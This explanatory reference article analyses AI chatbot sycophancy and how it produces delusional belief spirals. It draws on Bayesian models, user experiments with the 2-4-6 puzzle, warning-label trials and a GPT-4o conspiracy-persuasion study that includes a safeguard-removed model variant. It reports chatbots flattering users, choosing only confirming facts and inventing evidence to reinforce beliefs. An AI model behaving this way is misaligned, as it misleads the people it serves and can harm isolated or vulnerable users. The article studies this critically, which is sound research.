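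With ten headlines, an alarming reply to her doubts should multiply the odds of danger by only 1.006, because a flatterer could nearly always have found an alarming headline. A reassuring reply should multiply the odds of safety by about 58, because it means that all ten headlines were reassuring. (These multipliers are this reference's own calculations.) As the supply of facts grows, each supporting fact becomes weaker evidence, but the naive user keeps giving it full weight.

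*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* gives a general proof that a large group of users makes no progress towards the truth from this kind of evidence. Each user picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to how much she believes it and tells the chatbot, which gives her an example drawn as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have named, the examples follow exactly the distribution she already expected. They therefore contain no new information, and her average belief is the same after the update as before it. Each individual still becomes more and more confident in some hypothesis, because she takes every example as independent support.

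The factual sycophant with two headlines is a milder case. It must draw its examples from the day's headlines rather than from an imagined world in which the user is right, so some of the truth reaches her even when it is unwelcome. On average, its users do learn. As the number of headlines grows, the chatbot approaches the extreme described in the proof.

### Whether the user is an ideal Bayesian

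Chandra and colleagues say in their paper's title that sycophancy can cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". Whether the naive user fits that description is debatable, because she is wrong about the chatbot, her only source of information, and never reconsiders her view of it.

The researchers have good reasons for calling the user rational. She calculates perfectly, forgets nothing, starts with no preference and has no wish to be proved right. Bayes' rule does not dictate what she should assume about a source at the outset. The researchers wanted to find out whether spirals require lazy or irrational thinking, so they needed a user who was free of both. Economists and philosophers often use the word this way. Weatherall and colleagues, for example, call their policy makers rational even though they ignore the propagandist's selection of evidence.

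The objection is that modelling the source is part of the reasoning. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error in cases like Monty Hall to "conditioning within the wrong sample space", and reserves the term "naive conditioning" for updating on the bare fact. By that standard, the user does make an error of reasoning. The earlier guarantee, which limits an undecided Bayesian's chance of a catastrophic spiral to about 1%, holds even for a biased source, as long as she knows how it selects what to report. If she knew the factual sycophant's rule, its sycophancy rate and the number of headlines, the limit would apply at every value of π. Her false assumption therefore accounts for all of the risk above 1% in the table, which is nearly all of the risk.

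The naive user's vulnerability does not show that real people would do worse, although The Decoder reports that the researchers present the model as an upper bound on human robustness. They argue that if an ideal user is vulnerable, real people should be more so. But the naive user reasons perfectly without suspecting flattery, and a person who reasons badly but does suspect it may well be safer. The model does establish that a user can spiral without reasoning badly, which is what the researchers needed to show.

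The selection rule is also hard for a user to know. Grünwald and Halpern warn that reasoning without it is likely to give highly misleading answers, but they add that people often can't work out what it is. To weigh one reply correctly, the user would need to know how many facts the chatbot had available and what it would have said if she had voiced the opposite opinion, but she sees only the reply she got. "Ideal reasoner with a mistaken premise" is probably the fairest description of her, and some mistake in the premise is hard to avoid in an ordinary conversation.

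The naive user never corrects her mistake because she is certain that the chatbot is impartial, and Bayes' rule cannot change a belief that starts at certainty. While she is undecided, an impartial chatbot would agree with her in about 50% of its replies, whereas a factual sycophant at π = 1 with two headlines would agree in about 74%. Almost anyone keeping count would begin to doubt the chatbot's impartiality after a few dozen rounds, but she has to attribute the high rate of agreement to chance.

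## A user who knows the chatbot may be selecting facts

Chandra and colleagues considered awareness campaigns, such as journalism, public service messages and mandatory warnings on AI products, which would try to make the naive user less certain that the chatbot is impartial. To estimate how much these would help, they simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and infers its sycophancy rate during the conversation. Few campaigns could teach people as much as the model assumes, because this user knows everything about how the chatbot chooses its replies except how often it is sycophantic.

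### Who models whom

The researchers defined the informed user through a hierarchy of four levels. Level 0 is the impartial chatbot. Level 1 is the naive user, who interprets every reply as if it came from that chatbot. Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which picks its replies to suit a naive user. Level 3 is the informed user, who knows that the chatbot picks its replies this way. The hierarchy stops there, so the chatbot never adapts to the informed user's suspicion.

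She starts with even odds on whether vaccines are safe, and she considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, so her initial estimate of π is 50%. After each reply, she updates both beliefs together. For every combination of an answer about vaccines and a value of π, she works out how likely the chatbot was to give that reply to what she had just said, then shifts her belief towards the combinations that made the reply more likely.

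The user detects sycophancy from how the chatbot's replies change with her own messages. An impartial chatbot reports alarming headlines just as often after she defends vaccines as after she doubts them, while a sycophantic one selects facts that support whichever view she has just expressed.

The table shows this reference's own calculation of how the first reply affects each user if she has voiced doubts about safety.

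| First reply | Belief | Naive user | Informed user, inventing sycophant | Informed user, factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Confidence in danger | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| Alarming | Estimate of π | 0% | 56% | 53% |
| Reassuring | Confidence in safety | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Reassuring | Estimate of π | 0% | 33% | 45% |

A sycophantic chatbot that invents facts might have sent the alarming reply whatever the truth about vaccines, so the informed user gives that reply little weight and becomes more suspicious of the chatbot. It would never have sent the reassuring reply to flatter her, so that reply must be impartial, and she gives it full weight.

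This method works best while she is undecided. Suppose she has become frightened and almost always voices doubts, and 70% of the replies are alarming. An inventing sycophant would produce this result if vaccines were dangerous and π were 25%, but also if vaccines were safe and π were 50%. To tell the two apart, she would have to say that vaccines are safe, which she now seldom does, and see how often the chatbot agreed: 55% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second.

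### Results for the informed user

The informed user had far fewer catastrophic spirals than the naive user. With the inventing sycophant, her rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for every π from 0.1 to 0.5. Her rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because the chatbot agreed so consistently that she soon recognized it as sycophantic.

The trade publication PPC Land points out that the vertical axis of the chart for informed users ends at 0.015, whereas the one for naive users runs to 0.6. At π = 0.5, about 31% of naive users spiral with the sycophant that invents facts, compared with at most 1.5% of informed users, so awareness cuts the rate at least twentyfold.

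When π is high, though, she is safe only because she stops learning from the chatbot. Her estimate of π tends to end up near the true rate, so she discounts almost everything the chatbot reports, and her belief about vaccines stays close to 50%. With a less sycophantic chatbot, she works out that some replies are informative and on average moves towards the truth.

The researchers also paired her with the control chatbot that invents headlines at random. It generally caused significantly fewer spirals than the sycophant that invents headlines, but not when π was 0.8 or higher. Random inventions are harder for her to detect than flattery because they have no connection with her messages.

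When the two remedies were combined, with the informed user talking to a factual sycophant, her rate of catastrophic spirals was lower than the naive user's. But it still rose with π, and from π = 0.2 it was significantly above the impartial baseline. The factual sycophant also misled her more than either of the chatbots that invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selecting true facts leaves weaker statistical evidence than inventing false ones.

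### Why the truthful chatbot misleads her more

A sycophant that states only facts is harder to detect than one that invents them. At π = 0.5, an inventing sycophant agrees with an undecided user in 75% of its replies and a factual one in 62%, compared with 50% for an impartial chatbot. By this reference's own calculation, the user needs four or five times as many replies to distinguish a factual sycophant from an impartial chatbot as she needs for an inventing one, at the same level of confidence.

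But the difficulty of detecting sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because the factual sycophant would mislead her more even if she knew for certain that π = 1. The inventing sycophant's replies would then give her no information about vaccines, so she would stay at 50% and never spiral. The factual sycophant's replies would still be informative, so her belief would keep moving, usually towards the truth. Her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood would still be between about 0.8% and 1% (own calculation).

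A chatbot limited to true facts misleads her more than one that can invent them, partly because she is right to listen to it. An undecided user who knows that a chatbot always flatters her and chooses from two true headlines gets about a third more evidence per reply than she would from an impartial chatbot, because a reply that contradicts her reveals both headlines. With ten headlines to choose from, contradictions are so rare that she gets only about a seventh as much evidence as from an impartial chatbot. (These are this reference's own calculations, measuring evidence by the expected change in the logarithm of her odds.) The higher spiral rate is therefore not a reason to let chatbots invent things.

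### A ceiling of one in 99

The limit of about 1% on an undecided Bayesian's chance of a catastrophic spiral also applies to the informed user, because her model of the chatbot is correct. She starts from even odds, so by Bayes' rule, each possible conversation up to the moment when she first becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous is at least 99 times as likely if they are dangerous as if they are safe. The same is true of the total probability of these conversations. That total can't exceed 1 if vaccines are dangerous, so it can't exceed 1/99, or about 1.01%, if they are safe.

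Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, proves the general version, which D. Kerridge published in 1963. The chance that a Bayesian's confidence in the truth ever falls to p is at most p/(1 − p) times her initial odds against the truth, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Ville's inequality (1939) gives the same limit. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) presents a form of it as a "universal bound" on misleading evidence and credits the name to the statistician Richard Royall.

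The informed user's 1/99 bound is an average over the sycophancy rate, π, because she doesn't know π and the proof averages over all the values she considers possible. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the same caveat for a similar bound in experiments, where the error rate for a particular effect size can exceed the limit on the average. Likewise, the informed user's rate can exceed 1.01% at some values of π if it is lower at others.

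The claim that she "remains vulnerable" is true in the sense that the researchers tested, since her rates were significantly above the baseline. But with 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant. Some error is also expected at 99% confidence. If vaccines were as likely to be dangerous as safe, and every value of π were equally likely, up to one in 100 of the informed users who became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous would be wrong.

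The researchers argue that small increases matter at scale, but this argument is much stronger for naive users than for informed ones. If a billion undecided people each read 100 impartial headlines of this strength, about 7 million would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood. If everyone were an informed user, sycophancy could add at most about 3 million to that number, averaged over π. If everyone were naive and π were 0.5, the factual sycophant would add about 50 million and the one that invents facts about 300 million (own calculations).

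### What the informed user has to know

The ceiling applies only if the user's model of the chatbot is right, which is difficult for a real user to achieve. Suppose she knows that the chatbot always flatters her and never invents anything, but thinks it chooses from two headlines when it actually has ten. She would discount its agreement far too little. By this reference's own calculation, about 48% of such users would have a catastrophic spiral, compared with 49% of naive users.

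Overestimating the number of headlines is risky too. If she assumed there were ten when there were only two, a single alarming reply just after she had defended vaccines would raise her confidence that they were dangerous from 50% to 98%, because she would treat the contradiction as near proof.

*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that Bayes' rule guarantees little to someone with a wrong model of her source. If there are finitely many possibilities and she starts by giving each a nonzero probability, she can end up with essentially any belief. People who learn from an awareness campaign that chatbots flatter still won't know how many facts a chatbot found before it chose one.

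### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, in which someone influences a rational person by controlling the evidence she gets. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge believes 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

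The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

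The example supports the researchers' point that understanding a strategy does not make someone immune to it. But the judge has no false beliefs, since she correctly believes that half of the people she convicts are guilty. The prosecutor benefits because she is willing to convict when the probability of guilt is only 50%. If she required 99%, even his best investigation would lead her to convict only about 0.4% of innocent defendants and 30.3% of all defendants (own calculation).

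A catastrophic spiral also requires 99% confidence. Suppose a persuader had the prosecutor's full control over the evidence and wanted an undecided user to fear vaccines. If vaccines were safe, then by Kerridge's law he could make her 99% sure they were dangerous at most one time in 99. The analogy therefore explains why awareness doesn't eliminate the risk, but it also implies that the risk stays small.

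The analogy is more worrying for decisions that people make with less confidence. An undecided user has at most an 11% chance of reaching 90% confidence in a falsehood, but up to a 33% chance of reaching 75%. Someone who is 75% confident that a vaccine is dangerous might well postpone the vaccination. A chatbot that only tries to please the user in each round would not necessarily come close to these limits.

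### Assuming the worst from silence

Two papers from 1981 reached a much more hopeful conclusion about selective honesty. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxed apples who may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she assumes the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the exact number.

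Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for chatbots, a ban on false statements and a suspicious public would be enough to ensure full disclosure.

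Unravelling requires the buyer to know that there is something to disclose. Grossman's buyer knows that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". A chatbot user can't check this. If the chatbot mentions an allergic reaction but no large safety trial, it may have left a trial out or found none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme of later research, which is that unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

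Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. An informed user of a factual sycophant is in a similar position, since the chatbot reports one headline and omits the others. She interprets the selection correctly but never sees the remaining facts.

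The salesman also discloses because silence would lose him sales. The simulated chatbot has no such incentive because it chooses replies to please a naive user, regardless of how the informed user reacts. Users' reactions do shape real chatbots through training, but they may encourage sycophancy instead of disclosure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a strongly sycophantic chatbot an average of 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66.

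People are also less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a reply left out.

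### People who notice the flattery

The informed user discounts flattery because she only wants to know whether vaccines are safe. Real people may also want support, and noticing that a chatbot flatters them does not always make them trust it less. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral.

In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants compared an overly agreeable chatbot to a "yes man" and took it less seriously. Another participant thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" to a user with credible arguments. A user who already believes she is right would see flattery the same way, as a response to her good reasoning.

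Other users recognise the flattery and value it. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for health and relationship advice, one participant complained that chatbots were "too pro-me", but those who welcomed the agreeableness often lacked people who could support them in the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9% of the online ChatGPT discussions it examined raised serious concerns about sycophancy, while some users defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

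These studies show that both reactions occur, but they can't establish how common each is among people at risk of a delusional spiral. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may reasonably accept flattery, but she makes a mistake if she then treats the chatbot's agreement as evidence about vaccines or a mathematical discovery.

### Whether warnings work

A warning label can therefore fail even if people read and believe it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and three saw a banner throughout the conversation. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second warned that the chatbot "may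 agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added to this warning a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings made participants trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But neither reliably changed how sure participants were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings could still have had a small benefit, because the confidence intervals for participants' belief that they were right extend to a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

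A brief warning worked much better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% and did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

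One warning may have worked and the other failed because the chatbots pushed people in different directions. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against anyone who started with a clear opinion, so the warning gave people a reason to keep that opinion. A sycophantic chatbot supports the user's opinion, so heeding a warning about it means giving up welcome support. The political subject matter is probably not the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not curb the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions. But the experiments also differed in their wording and in what they measured, and nobody has yet tested the same warning against both kinds of pressure.

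Neither experiment tested delusions, and the people most at risk may be hard to reach. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) argues that isolated people and those with mental health problems may be the least likely to learn about chatbots' limitations on their own. It calls for public education and mandatory disclosure.

European law now requires a narrower disclosure than the warnings in these experiments. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required interactive AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. According to PPC Land, these rules do not cover bias in how a system selects its responses. The required notice is closest to the plain label that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

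## People shown only valid examples in a rule-discovery experiment

The simulated users follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the simulations can't show whether a one-sided choice of true facts also misleads real people. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University tested this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, published in February 2026. Some of their chatbots could show only correct examples but chose them in different ways.

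### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. An experimenter told them whether each set fitted. Many people guessed something like "even numbers rising by two" and proposed sets that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. The experimenter truthfully answered yes to all of these, because the rule was only that the numbers had to rise. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt, although 21 found it eventually.

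Testing a guess with examples that should fit it can reveal that the guess is too broad, because some of those examples may not fit the rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which sets similar puzzles for language models, credits Klayman and Ha with showing in 1987 that the best kind of test depends on how the guess and the rule overlap. When the rule is broader than the guess, as it usually is with 2-4-6, every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so these tests can't reveal the error.

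Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat pick the examples, instead of letting participants propose their own. They also changed the rule, which now required all three numbers to be even. Everyone started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed two more sequences, one at a time, and participants guessed and rated again after each.

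### Five ways of choosing examples

The researchers recruited 557 people online and assigned each to one of five chatbots. The confirming chatbot was told to show sequences that fit both the true rule and the participant's guess. To someone who guessed "increases by two", it might show 8-10-12. The disconfirming chatbot was told to show sequences that fit the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. The random chatbot ignored the guess and used a fixed list of random even-number sequences.

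These three could show only valid examples. The other two had no instructions about which sequences to choose. The default chatbot ran the game, and the agreeable one also had to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically. Batista and Griffiths write that the model selected valid examples, but they give no count of exceptions for these two chatbots.

| Chatbot | Restricted to valid sequences? | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
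|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Yes | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No | 11.8% | Shown only in a graph |
| Confirming | Yes | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Comparing the confirming and random chatbots best isolates the effect of selecting which true facts to show, because both showed only valid sequences. People with the random chatbot found the rule about three and a half times as often as people with the confirming one, a gap of 21 percentage points. The paper includes no significance test for this pair, but this reference calculates that, with roughly 100 people per condition, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments.

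The paper puts more emphasis on the default chatbot, whose users found the rule only a fifth as often as the random chatbot's users did. This result is more relevant to everyday use, since nobody had told the default chatbot to confirm anything. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons for its behaviour, including that it may have taken a stated guess as a request for verification, or that its training may have rewarded agreement. It may also have a confirmation bias of its own, which *Failing to Falsify* finds in language models when they have to solve Wason's puzzle themselves.

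The large fall in confidence with the random chatbot is mostly a good sign. Ratings can't go below zero, so these participants' average confidence must have started at 57 or higher, after they had seen only three numbers. Two more sequences then showed most of them that they had been wrong. But about 70% of the group didn't find the rule, so impartial examples were much better at making people doubt their guesses than at leading them to the right answer.

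Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one.

### One example and a factor of 125

A small version of the game shows how much it matters how the chatbot chooses its examples. (The figures in this part and the next are this reference's own calculations.) Suppose only even numbers from 2 to 20 are allowed, and the user is undecided between two rules. "Rising by two" allows 8 sequences, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. "Any three even numbers" allows 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, because the numbers can repeat and come in any order. The user guesses "rising by two", and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12, which fits both rules.

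If she thinks the chatbot drew this sequence at random from all those the true rule allows, she gives it a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. She therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 125, which raises her confidence in it from 50% to 99.2%. A second such example would raise the odds to more than 15,000 to 1. An example that fits two rules favours the one that allows fewer possibilities, which psychologists call the size principle.

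Now suppose she knows that the chatbot chose a valid sequence to fit her guess. It had the same 8 sequences to choose from whether the narrow rule or the broad rule is true. The example was equally likely either way, so her confidence should stay at 50%.

Restricting the chatbot to valid examples does not protect her here, because every sequence that fits her guess also fits the true rule. The user who thinks she has found a formula for primes is in a similar position. If her formula is n² + n + 41, a chatbot can show her 40 primes before it reaches a value that isn't prime.

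The restriction does help someone whose guess is too broad in some respect. Suppose she guesses "any rising numbers" and the game allows whole numbers from 1 to 20. There are 1,140 rising three-number sequences, but only 120 of them use only even numbers. If the true rule also requires even numbers, a confirming chatbot has to pick from those 120. A user who understands how the chatbot chooses would multiply the odds of the even-number rule, relative to her own, by 9.5 for each example. In effect, she would notice that the numbers in the examples supporting her guess were all even.

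### Why the average belief does not move

Batista and Griffiths need only a few steps to prove that a group of users makes no progress when the chatbot draws its examples from their own guesses. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a rule h, and p(d | h) for the probability of an example d if that rule is true. After seeing d, she updates:

new belief in h = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability she assigned to d before seeing it, which is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the rules she considers possible. It is also how often the chatbot shows d, averaged over the guesses she might have made. This is because she names each rule in proportion to how much she believes it, and the chatbot then draws its example as if that rule were true. Her average new belief in h is therefore her new belief after each example times p(d), summed over all examples. The two p(d) terms cancel,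 leaving the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all examples. Since the probabilities of all examples under a given rule add up to 1, that sum is p(h), the belief she started with.

If 1,000 users are undecided between the two rules in the small game, about 500 guess "rising by two" and see a sequence that rises by two. The other 500 guess "any three even numbers" and see a random even-number sequence, which rises by two for about 4 of them. The 504 users who saw a sequence rising by two become 99.2% sure of the narrow rule. The other 496 saw a sequence that doesn't fit the narrow rule, so they become certain of the broad one. The average confidence in the narrow rule is 504 × 0.992 ÷ 1,000, or 50%, the same as at the start.

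Nearly everyone is now sure of a rule, but the result would be the same whichever rule was true. If the broad rule were true and the chatbot had drawn sequences from it regardless of what people guessed, about 992 of the 1,000 people would have reached the truth and 8 would have been misled.

The theorem and the experiment use slightly different chatbots. The one in the theorem can show any example that fits the person's guess, so it would show odd numbers to someone who guessed "odd numbers", even though the real rule forbids them. The confirming chatbot in the experiment could show only examples that also fit the real rule. This difference doesn't matter when the guess is narrower than the rule.

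The theorem also predicts that the average belief in the right rule should be the same at the end as at the start. The paper doesn't report how many people had the right rule in the first round, so its results can't confirm this directly. They do support two looser predictions, that people shown confirming examples become more confident and that fewer of them find the rule than people shown impartial examples.

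### What people assumed about the chatbot

Confidence had limited room to rise by more than 9.5 points, though that rise looks small beside a factor of 125. Random assignment makes it likely that all five groups began with similar confidence, and the random group began with an average of at least 57.

People may also follow the size principle only loosely. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when the experimenter told them explicitly that the examples came from the category in question, but still not consistently. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* also finds that the conclusions people draw from examples depend heavily on how they think the examples were selected.

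Batista and Griffiths didn't report asking participants how they thought the chatbot picked its sequences. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of examples changed people's beliefs, but not that people mistook selected examples for random ones, which is the theory's assumption. Some may simply have kept a guess because it had worked three times in a row.

### Weak points in the evidence

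One of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions was that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one. Fewer did, 8.4% against 14.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143). Its 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 points lower with the confirming chatbot to 2.9 points higher. The effect on confidence was much clearer, with a gap of about 30 points between the two groups.

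The disconfirming chatbot may have done little to help people discover the rule because its examples could disprove one wrong guess and suggest another. Someone who sees 2-8-14 after 2-4-6 must give up "increases by two" but can switch to "increases by equal steps". The researchers counted any rule narrower than "even numbers" as wrong. Random sequences can eliminate more guesses at once. Three different even numbers in random order form a rising sequence only one time in six, so two such sequences would usually rule out every guess that requires the numbers to rise. The random chatbot may therefore have helped more partly because its examples were varied, and not only because they were chosen without regard to the participant's guess.

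The paper also describes the default chatbot as indistinguishable from the confirming one. For discovery rates, this claim relies on an equivalence test that treats any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as negligible. That margin is about twice the default chatbot's discovery rate of 5.9%. It is also larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots, which the paper counts as a real difference.

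Dropout was uneven. With the random chatbot, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% for the confirming one. People who met sequences they couldn't explain may have given up. But dropout can't account for the main results. If everyone who gave no final guess to the random chatbot had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would still have been about 25%. If everyone without a final rating had lost no confidence at all, the average fall would still have been about 48 points. (Both are this reference's own estimates.)

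The larger uncertainty is how far a number puzzle resembles a delusional spiral. Participants earned $1.10, and half finished in under five and a half minutes. They had no personal stake in the answer, and a wrong rule such as "even numbers rising by two" was partly right, since every sequence it allowed was valid. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the participants did not lose touch with reality. They are unsure whether the effect would be weaker for political or social beliefs, because these are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on such topics. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to beliefs that people care about.

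### A larger experiment with a different result

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but a larger experiment on related questions found much less harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes about some decisions and made the others alone.

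On average, 62% of the considerations that the chatbot, running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet people's choices moved away from their leanings. Talking to the chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

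A second version of the chatbot, instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning, gave a higher share of supporting considerations, 77%. The benefit disappeared, but this version did not push people significantly further apart than deciding alone. Across both versions, the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. In the number puzzle, the agreeable chatbot's praise likewise did not lower discovery below the default chatbot's rate, so the choice of content seems to matter more than tone in both experiments.

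The experiments' results most likely differ because more unwelcome information reached people in one than in the other. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle had to withhold everything that contradicted the guess, whereas 38% of the considerations from Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot went against the user. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that these considerations carried extra weight because people had overlooked them. But their chatbot was not limited to true statements, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selective truth.

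*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also found a smaller effect on confidence than the number puzzle experiment did. Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the increase did not differ significantly between sycophantic and objective chatbots. Their discussions were also short, averaging between three and four exchanges.

These results are compatible with the simulations. A factual sycophant with two headlines and π = 0.5 also agrees with an undecided user about 62% of the time, though this figure counts replies rather than considerations. Most of its simulated users move towards the truth, but about 6% have a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds. An average taken after a few minutes of conversation would show the improvement but could easily miss the spirals.

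## A chatbot told to argue for conspiracies using only accurate claims

Conspiracy theories resemble the beliefs in a delusional spiral more than number puzzles do, and true facts seem to support many of them. In January 2026, Costello and colleagues reported three preregistered studies in which 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the third study, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It became much less persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy, but on average it still increased people's belief in the theory.

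### Three versions of the same conversation

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the origin of COVID-19. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

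The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the safety organisation FAR.AI had retrained so that it rarely refused requests. The second used the standard model with its usual safeguards. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to lie and invent evidence. The third study used the standard model again, but with instructions to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the conspiracy had never happened.

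| Version of GPT-4o | Participants in the study | Average rise in belief when it argued for the conspiracy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 |
| Standard safeguards | 814 | 11.9 |
| Standard safeguards, accurate arguments only | 818 | 4.6 |

The standard safeguards made little difference, while the accuracy instruction removed more than half of the rise in belief. The remaining rise was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 6.6 points. When the chatbot argued against the conspiracy, belief fell by 11 to 13 points in every study, so the instruction did not make it less persuasive in that role.

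The researchers randomly assigned people to a side of the argument but not to a version of the chatbot, since each version had its own study. Differences between the participants could therefore explain some of the drop, but probably not much of it, because the effect of arguing against the conspiracy hardly changed.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

The instruction to use only accurate claims raised the average accuracy rating of the chatbot's claims from 77 to 90 out of 100 when it argued for a conspiracy.

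The accuracy requirement also sometimes led the chatbot to argue against the conspiracy. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the conspiracy, it did not try to, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the chatbot often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Similarly, the factual sycophant has to report an unwelcome headline when neither of its headlines supports the user.

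When the chatbot did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% as large as with standard safeguards alone. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the conversations in which it changed sides, but their figures suggest a more even split. By this reference's calculation, belief rose by about 7.8 points when the chatbot complied, so weaker arguments account for roughly four of the seven points lost between the second and third studies, and changing sides accounts for the other three.

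This split is only approximate, because the chatbot probably gave up on the theories that were hardest to defend. For a fairer comparison, the researchers identified the conspiracies that the chatbot would have argued both for and against. Even among these, arguing for the conspiracy moved people about 3 points less than arguing against it, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero.

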